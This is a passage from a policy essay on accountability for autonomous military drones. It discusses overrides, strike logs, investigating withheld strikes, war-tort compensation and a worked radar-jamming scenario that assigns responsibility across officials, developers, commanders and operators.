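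Filler doubts that last-second overrides offer much control when events move faster than people can react. He would rely on testing, limits and careful authorisation beforehand. An override can even leave the operator worse off, because investigators can easily ask why he did not use it. Filler warns that blame tends to fall on the lowest ranks while senior leaders plead that they lacked knowledge or control. Devitt calls a soldier in this position a "cooked apple", someone of sound character whom a complicated system has deprived of the information and control that responsibility requires.

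The best protection is to record what the operator saw and how long he had to respond. An inquiry could then tell whether he ignored a clear warning for two minutes or had four seconds and a blurred image. The commander should also state in the orders that if the link fails, as in the radar case, the operator is not accountable for what the drone does next.

### Records and investigations

A useful record would include the options the drone rejected. In the radar case, investigators would want to know how many people the drone detected and with what confidence, which line of the menu it followed, and whether the missile was still available. If the drone follows a fixed menu, the reason for rejecting the strike is the condition that was met. The reason is harder to recover from a language model, because the explanation is also generated by the model and may not describe what led to the choice.

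Filler points out that such a log can be fuller than anyone's memory, but it is only evidence, and somebody still has to use it to hold a person to account. He also wants the names of the people who accepted risks, made design compromises or took shortcuts, which the drone's own log would not contain. Bo notes that control over such systems is spread among many people, including the programmers who set the basic parameters and the workers who label the training data. If investigators see only the last few minutes, they will probably blame the people on duty then.

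Records can also be destroyed. In 1998 an American military jet flying too low in the Italian Alps cut a cable-car line and killed twenty people. A military jury acquitted the pilot of manslaughter, but he and his navigator were later dismissed from the Marine Corps over the destruction of a videotape from the flight. Tamper-resistant storage, with a copy held outside the unit, would make records harder to destroy. If the enemy still shoots the drone down and destroys its log, the signed menu and the test results will be the best evidence left.

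Armed forces should investigate withheld strikes as well as completed ones, or people will favour whichever mistake nobody examines. Drug regulators face a similar problem. Henry Miller, who led the American team reviewing the first genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s, was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Patients who suffer while a good drug awaits approval are much harder to see than patients harmed by a bad one, and people who die because a strike did not happen are similarly hard to see.

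An armed force that withheld thousands of strikes could not examine each one closely, but it could investigate every case in which somebody died and a random sample of the rest. People may hide mistakes if what they tell investigators can end their careers. For this reason, the U.S. Air Force keeps safety investigations, in which some testimony is confidential, separate from investigations that can support legal or disciplinary action. Drone units would need both kinds, since confidential testimony helps fix the software but does little for a bereaved family.

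### Payment without a crime

In *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) proposes that states be required to pay for harm to civilians in armed conflict, whether or not the act that caused it was lawful. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. War torts would exist alongside war crimes, as torts exist alongside crimes in domestic law. Crootof expects them to help more victims get compensation and to give states a reason to reduce civilian harm.

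This would help the heart patient's family in the ambulance case. They would have to show that the jamming contributed to his death, but not that anyone meant to harm him, that the jamming was an attack or even that it broke a rule. Causation might be difficult to show if he would probably have died anyway, but a log of the jammer's frequencies and times would help. Once the state expected to pay for such deaths, the ministry would also have a financial reason to test its jammers near civilian radio networks.

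The proposal covers only civilians, so it does nothing for the aircrew's families. Their own state could set up a similar scheme for service members who die because a machine departed from an order, but the families would receive money without an explanation of the deaths, as most already do through pensions. A rich state might even treat the payments as a fee for careless jamming, so an inquiry should follow each payment.

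The more serious objection is that states will not agree to this. *The Case for War Torts* (Crootof 2022) suggests that Russia's war in Ukraine might provide the political impetus for a permanent institution. In 2023 the Council of Europe set up a register of damage for claims against Russia, but the governments behind it want another state to pay. Promising to pay for the effects of their own lawful operations is a much bigger step. Voluntary payments are a better precedent. American forces made many in Iraq and Afghanistan without admitting fault, and the families of the people killed in the cable car received compensation despite the pilot's acquittal. A single state could turn this practice into a legal right for anyone its drones harm, without waiting for a treaty.

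### The radar case with these arrangements in place

The strongest combination is probably a signed menu of options, legal review of each option, unequal override powers that all carry the same duty to explain, protected records, and payment by the state. The moral gambit adds little for foreseeable failures, because the people who sign the menu have already accepted those failures.

Suppose the ministry approves the menu above, knowing that the jammer fails one time in five, and the commander signs it for this mission. Because she has to sign for that failure rate, she has to plan for it, so she orders the aircrew to turn back if their warning receiver shows that the radar is still tracking them. If this rule saves them in three out of four cases where the jamming fails, their expected deaths fall from 0.20 to 0.05, the same as after a strike without such a rule. The order protects them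 more than most improvements to the drone's software would.

The drone loses its link, detects people beside the radar and jams it. The jamming fails, the receiver gives no warning in time and both crew members die. Nobody could use the override because the link was down. Who is accountable then depends on what the records show.

| What went wrong | Who answers | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
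| The jammer failed about as often as expected | The official who approved the menu, for accepting that risk to the crew in order to spare bystanders | The signed menu |
| The true failure rate was much higher and the developer knew | The developer, for misleading the ministry | The developer's own test results |
| Nobody had tested the jammer against this type of radar | The official who certified it, for approving it without evidence | The test and review files |
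| The commander used the menu in conditions it did not cover | The commander, for going beyond what she had signed | The mission order |
| The jammer had the wrong frequencies | The operator, or whoever gave him the list | The loading record |

Even in the first of these cases, where perhaps nobody did anything wrong, the official would owe the families an explanation, and the commander would have to tell them why the flight could not wait. If enough people reject those explanations, the ministry can change the menu before the next mission, and the next official will have to sign the new one.
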